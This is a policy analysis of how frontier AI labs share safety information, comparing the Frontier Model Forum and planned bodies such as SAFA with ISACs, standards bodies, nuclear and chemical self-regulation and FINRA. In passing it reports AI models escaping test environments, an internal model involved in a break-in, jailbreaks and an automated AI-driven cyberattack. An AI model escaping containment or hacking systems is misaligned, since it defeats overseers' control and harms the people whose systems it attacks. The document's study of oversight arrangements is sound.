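AI companies also see attacks on people outside their industry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a largely automated cyberattack that Anthropic discovered through its monitoring. In such cases the attacker uses the lab's product, and the organisations that most need the warning may be banks, hospitals or government agencies. These organisations cannot join the FMF, but many already belong to ISACs, and Meserole told Congress that the FMF's channel complements those of the ISACs. For attacks like this one, the best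 arrangement would be a regular channel from the labs to the ISACs, and wider FMF membership would add little.

The comparison with ISACs is weaker for a lab's knowledge of its own models. A bank that reports a fraudulent email reveals little to competitors about its loans or prices, but a lab that reports that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack tells competitors something about a product they will soon face. ISACs have no real equivalent of this report, so banks' willingness to share does not show that labs would share such findings.

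Accidents at AI labs are partly comparable to intrusions at banks. A bank that describes how intruders got in also admits a failure, and banks do sometimes make such reports. Unlike a bank, however, a lab whose model escaped from a test cannot blame a criminal, only its own model and precautions.

Carmakers offer a closer parallel because they also sell complex products that can injure people. They set up an ISAC in 2015 to share information about hacking threats to vehicles. By law, they must report safety defects to the US road safety regulator instead, within five working days of identifying them. The car industry relies on compulsory reports and public recalls for the facts that most embarrass manufacturers.

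Removing the sender's name also works less well for AI labs. In a centre with 5,000 members, a clue that rules out nine-tenths of the possible senders still leaves about 500. In the FMF, each recipient has only five possible senders to consider, so the same clue would probably identify the sender. The style of a model's answers might be enough to do so. Admitting more companies raises the chance of a leak, as in the model of a sharing club, but it also makes each report harder to trace. For reports of a lab's own failures, where embarrassment is the main obstacle to sharing, the extra anonymity could matter more than the extra secrecy of a small group.

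The AIS audits also suggest that the largest contributor's share would be the most useful figure if the FMF published totals for its own exchange, because the rise from 1 million to 10 million indicators in 2024 looked like a revival but came from one firm.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure industries. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. Such a centre could connect labs with the banks and hospitals that the FMF leaves out.

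Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was still going through government and he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials wanted to avoid copying what companies were already doing, or designing the center so poorly that the industry would later build its own. No launch was public by early December, more than 16 months after the plan.

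The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, welcomed the plan's interest in sharing but argued in its response, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, that the government should use existing centres. Like the FMF, it stands to benefit from that approach. The argument is still reasonable, since members trust existing bodies and AIS shows how hard it is to keep participants in a new one. But the FMF, the existing body with the most knowledge of frontier models, admits only frontier companies, so building on it would help other organisations only if it also passed warnings to them.

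CISA's position has also become less certain. In January 2025 it published a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, so it had some experience to build on. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that by November 2026, public discussion of the new task force had left the agency out. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. By contrast, a report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) called on the government to name AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of protecting it. AI companies would then have the same status as most industries with ISACs.

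In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of software flaws that people have found with AI, identifies the most urgent and avoids duplicate scanning. It sends some of the reports to an established system at Carnegie Mellon University, where staff work with software makers on fixes. Participation is voluntary and includes developers of open-source AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), so in that respect it is broader than the FMF.

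Unlike an AI-ISAC, GOLD EAGLE deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, not flaws in the AI itself. A lab could report a hole in a web browser, but nothing in the public descriptions suggests that GOLD EAGLE accepts reports of jailbreaks or escaped models. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted two weeks after the launch that the government had not explained how companies could take part or what confidentiality they could expect. The law firm also doubted whether a report sent through a university would count as sharing with the government under the 2015 Act, which would affect the report's legal protection.

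That protection will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 12 November the White House task force discussed how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for how AI developers report their own safety incidents, but adopted no rule on either.

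Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that some existing channels could probably handle AI threats too. He said it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing", even when attackers use AI. If so, the ISACs could do most of the work with better information from the labs. But Daniel's point is about attacks by people, as is the Action Plan's phrase "AI-security threat information". Unless officials interpret that phrase broadly, an AI-ISAC would leave out the labs' own accidents, much as the FMF's agreement seems to.

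## Open and restricted membership in standard-setting bodies

ISACs mostly pass on warnings about particular attacks, whereas a standard records a design or method that an industry agrees to use, such as the shape of a plug or the way to test a boiler valve. Rival companies have written standards together for more than a century, some in bodies open to anyone and others in closed groups, and economists have compared the results. Their findings apply best to the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) test methods, severity scales and safety procedures. They apply less well to jailbreak warnings, because a standard usually takes years to write.

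### Formal bodies and consortia

A formal standards body lets anyone with a stake in a standard help write it. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits such bodies and sets their due-process rules. A body must announce each project, invite public comments on the draft, answer objections and hear appeals. It must also balance its committees, which for safety standards usually means that no single interest, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats. Decisions need consensus, which ANSI defines as more than a simple majority but "not necessarily unanimity", as Simcoe (2010) notes in *Standard Setting Committees*.

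A consortium chooses its members, or sells them different rights at different prices. Companies often form one because formal standards bodies are slow. Some consortia write their own standards, as the makers of Blu-ray discs did, while others prepare proposals for a formal body to approve. Baron and Pohlmann (2013), in *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia*, found that consortia are more common for standards where many companies own the patents and technological rivalry is strong. Buyers usually give more weight to formal approval because they know that a small group of sellers has an interest in praising its own technology.

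A standard-setting body can be partly open, for example by letting everyone read its drafts but only a few companies vote. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone join its mailing lists and propose a standard. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) lets outsiders read its finished papers, but its six members choose the topics and approve new members.

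### What a standards process makes public

Take a standard for bicycle helmets. The committee has to publish the height from which a laboratory drops the helmet and the force that may reach the head inside. A manufacturer can meet the standard without telling anyone how many of its prototypes cracked. The same division runs through most standards work:

| Information | Usual treatment in a formal body | Counterpart in AI safety |
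|---|---|---|
| Drafts and objections | Open to anyone who takes part, and often to the public | Proposed rules for isolating a model during tests |
| Test methods | In the published standard, which may cost money to read | A procedure for grading jailbreaks |
| Patents that users of the standard would need | Many bodies require participants to declare them | Patents on a safety filter |
| A company's own test results | Private, unless a law or a customer requires them | A model's score on tests of hacking ability |
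| Accidents during development | Private, with the same exceptions | A model's escape from a test environment |
| Costs, prices and launch dates | Private, partly because of antitrust law | The same |

Open committees can still bring out some private information, because a company that objects to a draft has to give a reason. Suppose a draft would let models under test connect to one approved software server, and a lab knows that its own model escaped through such a server. The lab must either reveal the accident to explain its objection or keep quiet and let a bad rule pass. In a closed group it could object in confidence, though outsiders would benefit only if the group shared the better rule.

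Members of a standard-setting body can withhold information about their patents. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes how a computer-industry association approved a design for faster graphics in 1992, after its members had certified that they knew of no patents that would restrict its use. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Dell waited until manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers with the design before telling them that they were infringing its patent. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent against them.

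The memory-chip company Rambus belonged to a standards body from 1992 to 1996 without disclosing its application for a crucial patent, and internal emails showed that it intended to keep the application from the group. An appeals court nevertheless ruled in 2003 that the body's disclosure rule was too narrow to cover the case. The vague rule gave the other members little protection even against deliberate silence. The FMF's members rely on a contract whose text and penalties are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would protect members better.

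### Whose interests the rules serve

Chiao and colleagues began with the choices of a technology's sponsor, the company that owns it and wants others to adopt it. The sponsor needs a body whose endorsement will convince users. If the technology is plainly attractive, the sponsor can go to a friendly body and concede little. If the technology is weaker, the sponsor must win approval from a stricter body or offer users more, for example by licensing its patents for free. Chiao and colleagues therefore expected bodies that lean towards sponsors to require fewer concessions.

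Chiao and colleagues compiled the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting bodies in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They scored each body from 0 to 4 on how much it favoured sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority and having started after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body required, namely patent licences on free or reasonable terms and binding arbitration of disputes.

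The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to ask for less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness scale, against 1.6 for the others. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where sponsors had more choice. The study is limited because it includes only bodies that had survived, counts four very different features equally, and records written rules rather than how members behaved.

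The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would score at least 3 on this scale if it counts as a special interest group. All its members are companies and it was founded in 2023, but its voting rule is not public. The study suggests that a body of this kind would demand little of its members, and the FMF's sharing agreement does seem to allow each company to share nothing.

Disclosure rules, however, did not follow this pattern. Sponsor-friendly bodies were about as likely as others to require members to disclose their patents. They had good reason to, since companies that build products on a standard want to know whose patents they are using. Members of a company-run body may therefore require openness from one another while requiring little that benefits outsiders.

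Companies told Chiao and colleagues that disclosing patents put them at a disadvantage even when the patents were already public. A large company holds so many patents that rivals cannot tell which ones are important, and declaring one to a committee reveals that it is. Reporting an alarming test result likewise reveals to an AI lab's rivals which of its findings are important.

### Commercial rivalry and delay

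Simcoe used the IETF's public records to measure how commercial interests affect an open committee. He studied 2,601 draft documents from 1993 to 2003, as the internet went from a research network to a business. The share of IETF participants employed in the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001. For each committee, Simcoe calculated the share of mailing-list addresses with commercial domains, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

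Committees with more commercial members might be slow because they handled harder problems or because companies disputed whose technology to adopt. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that went through the same committees and reviews but carried no official endorsement, so companies had little reason to fight over them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committees with heavy commercial participation took 300 days longer on standards and 100 days longer on the other documents. The 100 days would reflect difficult technology or a slow chairman, and the remaining 200 would reflect those disputes.

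By this method, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The commercial share grew by about 30 points, which implies a delay of roughly eight months for a typical standard. The comparison is imperfect because authors could move a contested proposal to the unendorsed track. Simcoe allowed for this by inferring each proposal's intended track from the wording of its first draft.

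The IETF was open throughout the period, so openness alone cannot explain the slowdown. The amount of money that depended on the outcome did change. A closed group of the same companies might have fought just as hard, although it would have had fewer people to satisfy. In Simcoe's model, some delay is also worthwhile because proposals improve while the committee argues.

Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A company can win over a rival by licensing a patent or changing its product, but a university has less to trade. Academics and small developers could participate in an AI safety body's open committees and still have trouble getting their proposals approved.

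These delays also rule out a consensus process for urgent warnings. The unendorsed documents took 595 days on average, and the endorsed ones took 774. Only guidance that stays useful for years, such as a method for isolating models under test, could justify the wait.

### Consortia and research effort

Closed groups can also affect how much research companies do. In Gordon and colleagues' model of security information sharing, firms that pooled information spent less on protection. Evidence from standards consortia mostly points the other way. Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann found in *Standards, Innovation and Consortia* (2014) that innovation generally rose after a firm joined a consortium, but the effect weakened or reversed where companies competed hard for patent royalties.

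Their earlier draft, *R&D coordination in standard setting organizations* (2011), explains why the effect could go either way. Each firm i chooses how many inventions to develop for a standard, and its profit is:

V(X) × [s_i × (1 − r) + r × x_i / X] − c × x_i

Here x_i is the firm's number of inventions, X is the total for all firms, V(X) is the value of the standard, and c is the cost of an invention. Patent owners receive a fraction r of the value as royalties. The rest goes to companies that sell products, and s_i is the firm's share of those sales.

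An invention makes the standard more valuable for everyone, so firms do too little research when each leaves the work to the others. It also earns its owner a larger share of the royalties, and competition for that share leads firms to do too much. The second effect is stronger when total royalties exceed the total cost of the research. For example, if the research costs 20, firms do too much when royalties are 30 and too little when they are 10. A consortium that coordinates its members should correct either problem.

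Baron and colleagues studied how joining a consortium related to patent filings, using data from 1992 to 2008 on 242 companies, 578 standards and 14 consortia that worked alongside formal bodies. They took the presence of companies that do research but sell no products as a sign of a royalty race, because such companies earn only royalties. For standards where these companies were present, joining a consortium was associated with about 29 per cent fewer patent filings in the relevant fields, compared with about 15 per cent more for the other standards.

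Patent filings are only a proxy for research spending, and a firm may join a consortium because it already plans to do more research. The 2011 draft is marked preliminary and contains at least one apparent mistake, giving the same coefficient, to seven decimal places, for the effect of a consortium's size in both groups of standards. The figures for individual members differ between the groups, however, and the published abstract supports the same general pattern.

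AI safety research is probably among the standards work that attracts too little effort, since hardly anyone earns royalties from a better test for dangerous abilities. On this evidence, joining the FMF could lead a lab to do more safety research. That would answer one worry about sharing, but the results might stay inside the group. The companies in the study were filing patents, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. A lab that uses the FMF's private reports to improve a safeguard doesn't have to publish the improvement.

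Wireless telecommunications offers more direct evidence that consortia spread knowledge among their members. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) examines 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. Companies that had met in the same technical consortium were significantly more likely to cite one another's inventions in later patents essential to a mobile-phone standard. Some of that effect may come from companies joining consortia with partners whose work they already followed.

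### Two captured safety codes

Open membership and formal procedures do not stop a company from shaping a standard to its own advantage. The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules that many state and local governments adopt as law. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, had more than 30,000 members, including insurers, firefighters, manufacturers and public officials. Indian Head made plastic pipes for electrical wiring and proposed that the code allow them alongside steel ones. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting.

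Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel pipes for wiring, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied Tube, including sales agents, employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and one executive's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them and let the result stand.

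A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages before tripling. The Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's argument that antitrust law protected its conduct as an attempt to influence government. The Court held that a company may argue its case before a standards body on the merits, but may not stack the body with voters who share its interest in limiting competition.

In this case, open membership allowed the capture, because anyone could pay to join and vote. A closed body would have kept out the 230 recruits, but the steel companies might then have controlled admission and never faced a vote. Limiting each interest's share of the votes addresses the problem better than limiting membership. A waiting period before new members could vote would also have defeated this plan.

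*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a few insiders. The society's boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, until Hydrolevel introduced one with a short time delay and won an important customer in 1971. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code.

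He met the subcommittee's chairman, and they helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. It went out on the society's stationery and suggested that a time delay could leave a boiler unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to persuade customers not to buy from Hydrolevel. Neither the full subcommittee nor the public had seen the question, so the open procedures for writing the code did not protect Hydrolevel.

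The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the insiders had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to prevent such abuse. A jury had set damages at $3.3 million before tripling, but an appeals court ordered them recalculated.

The jailbreak severity scale could be open to similar abuse. Two assessors may honestly disagree about how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, and a lab could use a high rating for a competitor's model to sell its own. If engineers from one lab privately rated jailbreaks of another lab's model, the second lab would need to know who rated them and have a way to challenge the rating. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would need similar safeguards.

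### The Agentic AI Foundation

The largest recent attempt at wide membership in AI is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. It maintains shared software and technical rules for AI agents. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 22 October that it had 305 members, including the Gates Foundation, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Chinese company Ant Group.

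The Agentic AI Foundation sells membership in tiers. The fees below are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay more:

| Tier | Fee | Who may join | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | Eight members, with no places left | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Companies and other organisations | A say in electing a shared board seat |
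| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Companies and other organisations | Places in working groups, and the chance to lead them |
| Associate | Free | Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Taking part in the community, without a vote or board seat |

Tarn, the invented small developer, would pay $10,000 in total if it had fewer than 100 employees and did not yet belong to the Linux Foundation. An equal share of the FMF's 2025 revenue would be fifty times that. For that $10,000, Tarn could help draft proposals alongside the largest labs without owning a frontier model or publishing a safety framework.

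Power in the AAIF is concentrated among its eight Platinum members, who make up under 3 per cent of the membership. They include every FMF member except Meta, if Amazon is counted through its cloud business. In April, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" only for Platinum members. All eight Platinum places are taken, so a new member cannot buy a guaranteed board seat.

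The technical side is more transparent. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the board, described it in February (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Each Platinum member appoints one person to the technical committee, which sets the entry requirements for new projects. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may observe or watch the recordings. Members of every tier may join the working groups, which cover subjects such as security, identity and reliability.

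The right to take part does not guarantee influence. Pineda acknowledged in *A Stronger Voice* (2026), published on the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) site, that members with useful experience had found the route to contributing "foggy". The AAIF has since offered more of them the chance to lead working groups. Finished work is easier to access, since anyone can read the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, without joining (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*).

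The AAIF's record shows that leading labs can work in public with hundreds of other organisations, including Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic combined their approaches to interactive displays in an MCP extension that ChatGPT and Claude both support. But the AAIF deals with information that is unusually easy to share. A protocol gains value as more people use it, so keeping one secret would defeat its purpose. A lab that shares a jailbreak, by contrast, gains nothing from its wide circulation and may help people attack the lab's own models.

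Publishing a protocol also reveals little about the products that use it. Anthropic can publish the full Model Context Protocol (MCP) without disclosing how well Claude writes malicious software or how often it has escaped a test environment. The labs' willingness to share protocols is therefore weak evidence that they would share this kind of safety information with 305 members.

Security flaws in MCP most resemble the FMF's material. Nalley wrote publicly that attackers could trick MCP users into giving them access they should not have, and he described the fixes under discussion. Publicizing a design flaw makes sense because everyone who uses the design has to change their software. This reasoning does not extend to jailbreaks, which often have no patch for users to install.

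Sharing knowledge about containment would be a harder and more useful test of the AAIF's openness. One of the four projects it added in October is for running agents' tasks in isolation, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). Labs could build what they learned from the escapes of summer 2026 into shared software of this kind without publishing a usable attack or identifying which model escaped.

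## Industry bodies that enforce safety rules on their members

Because a company can help write a safety standard and then ignore it, some industries have set up self-regulatory organisations, which write rules for their members and enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for frontier AI, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). US nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers have tried self-regulation, with very different results.

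Membership in an industry body is selective when only some of the industry's companies may join or choose to, and universal when every company belongs. Secrecy is a separate matter of what the public can see, though arguments about closed groups often treat the two as the same. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is selective and mostly secret. The nuclear industry's body is also secret, but every operator belongs to it, so news of one company's failure can reach all the others without becoming public.

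### Nuclear power: secrets shared by every operator

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, but they understood the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. No such warning had reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open there. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted. US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly to circulate news of such events.

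Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO's methods and takes its title from the operators' fear that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Every couple of years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings. INPO does not make the ratings or the reports public.

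INPO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor, and embarrassing operators did not always make them improve. For years it privately criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other operators was much more effective once a regulator had shown that it could close a plant. Operators also have a financial reason to care about their ratings, because their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

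A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Commission withhold them because the operators would not normally make such material public. AI labs want similar assurance that the government will keep what they tell it confidential.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much INPO achieved. Emergency shutdowns at US plants became much rarer after 1980, but the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid over several years, damage that both INPO and the Commission had missed.

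INPO is an imperfect model for AI labs because the labs compete for the same customers. Most operators in INPO's early years were regional monopolies, so a utility that admitted a mistake did not lose customers to the others. But INPO survived when many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which suggests that an established information exchange can withstand some rivalry. Its record also supports sharing containment failures widely more than sharing jailbreaks widely, because an account of a stuck valve, unlike a jailbreak, is of little use to an attacker.

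### Chemicals: rules without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, three years after Canadian companies had started it. Members had to sign a set of principles and follow codes on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning. But they assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short. Membership was selective because chemical companies could choose not to join.

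Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year. They scored each plant by the gap between that estimate and its actual releases.

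King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members when measured against similar factories. If paint factories of a certain size normally release 10 units one year and 8 the next, a factory that goes from 12 to 11 has reduced its pollution but moved from 2 units above normal to 3. Larger companies, better-known ones and heavier polluters were more likely to join. The method accounts for lasting differences between companies, but members may have made their cheapest cuts before the programme began.

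Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found a similar result for pollution but a very different one for accidents. After adjusting for the kinds of companies that joined, they estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. In a separate study, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent.

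One possible explanation is that an explosion is immediately visible and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas few people notice a plant's routine emissions. If so, voluntary rules might do more to prevent AI models from escaping tests than to correct faults the public rarely sees, such as weak filters or a tendency to flatter users. The association later started requiring outside certification of members' management systems, so the programme King and Lenox studied no longer exists in that form.

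### Stockbrokers: compulsory membership and a government supervisor

US law has long recognised self-regulatory bodies for stockbrokers. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must now join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took its present form in 2007. According to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, more than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, some have representatives on its board, and it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

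FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm usually cannot continue in the business. Firms must report events such as serious customer complaints and criminal charges against staff, generally within 30 days. FINRA runs a free public database where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary record. Firms' other business information mostly stays confidential, so a customer can learn that FINRA has punished a broker but not everything its inspectors found.

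The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can review its penalties and its refusals to admit a firm. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm under a fast procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that FINRA, a private organisation, would be using government-like power without supervision.

Universal membership gives incomplete protection if the rules cover only part of what members do. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA's predecessor and then to FINRA, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority.

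### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled federal version

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a US organisation modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight, funding mostly from industry, and a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

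The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and set the scores above which a model counted as frontier-class. Developers of such models would at first voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. If the process worked, frontier models would then have to pass it before going on sale in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

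Under this plan, a company could not avoid the rules by declining to join, and competitors could not keep it out because they disliked it. However, the body would mainly review models about to be released. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release, so the review might not have covered it, much as Madoff's advisory business was largely outside FINRA's authority.

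The government was already working on a similar idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Labs had complained about unpredictable interventions, such as the export-control order that made Anthropic switch off two models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's recommendations. It was still undecided how the regulator would be funded, what it would test and what the SEC would do.

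Meta was the main company to resist. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to President Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the regulator. According to The Next Web, another person said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change his position, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Zuckerberg argued publicly that even a month's delay to a model would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. Such a regulator might delay Meta's models, but it might also delay those of Google and OpenAI, whose leaders supported the idea.

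David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, preferred something like the US film industry's voluntary ratings. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving tests. He said that Musk, who had praised Hassabis's proposal in July, supported film-style ratings. Film ratings matter because many cinemas avoid unrated films. The nearest equivalents to cinemas in AI are the cloud companies that sell other developers' models, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google also make their own models and would be judging their competitors' models.

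By September the federal plan had stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributed this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. Stan wrote that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

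### The plan for SAFA

The three companies began their discussions before Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his September essay on coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

The authority would have four main jobs, according to 李:

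- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. The White House also has an unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, which a group led by the National Security Agency had to develop, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A lab might therefore face two overlapping reviews, or use one to avoid the other.

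The working group had also not decided who could join SAFA or how. SAFA would decide which models were capable enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably not be covered at first, but they could be later if their models crossed that threshold, so they have an interest in who writes the standards now.

The choice of leaders will affect how independent the authority is. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a White House AI adviser until June and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Others under discussion for senior roles included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science.

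Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but Christiano's board seat would give OpenAI, a founding company, a closer link to the authority than its rivals have. The working group had not contacted everyone on the list.

The companies had not announced a launch or published a membership list or rules by early December 2026. They had hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

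### The White House accord

Five days after the SAFA report, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies said they believed each should have four layers of controls and audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists these as internal controls on models' abilities and behaviour, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee that reviews progress.

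The accord includes no enforcement mechanism. Connor Martin used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he noted that the accord describes what companies "should" do and uses the stronger word "will" only at the end, where the signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. He also argued that the accord does not change the labs' commercial incentives, since money spent on safety still earns less than money spent on better models.

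That promise to meet could overlap with SAFA, but the accord includes companies that are not among SAFA's planners:

| Company | Member of the FMF | Signed the accord | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA, xAI | No | Yes | No |

Meta resisted a regulator that could delay a release, then signed an accord without that power, so its position is less contradictory than it looks. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start. The accord brings xAI into a common set of commitments but not into the FMF's private exchange, and it does not publicly specify whether signatories must tell one another about accidents.

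The accord has since become a little more concrete. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The task force's deadline for hiring outside auditors is the end of December, so the labs will probably choose theirs before SAFA can say who is qualified. SAFA may then find it awkward to reject firms that its founders already employ.

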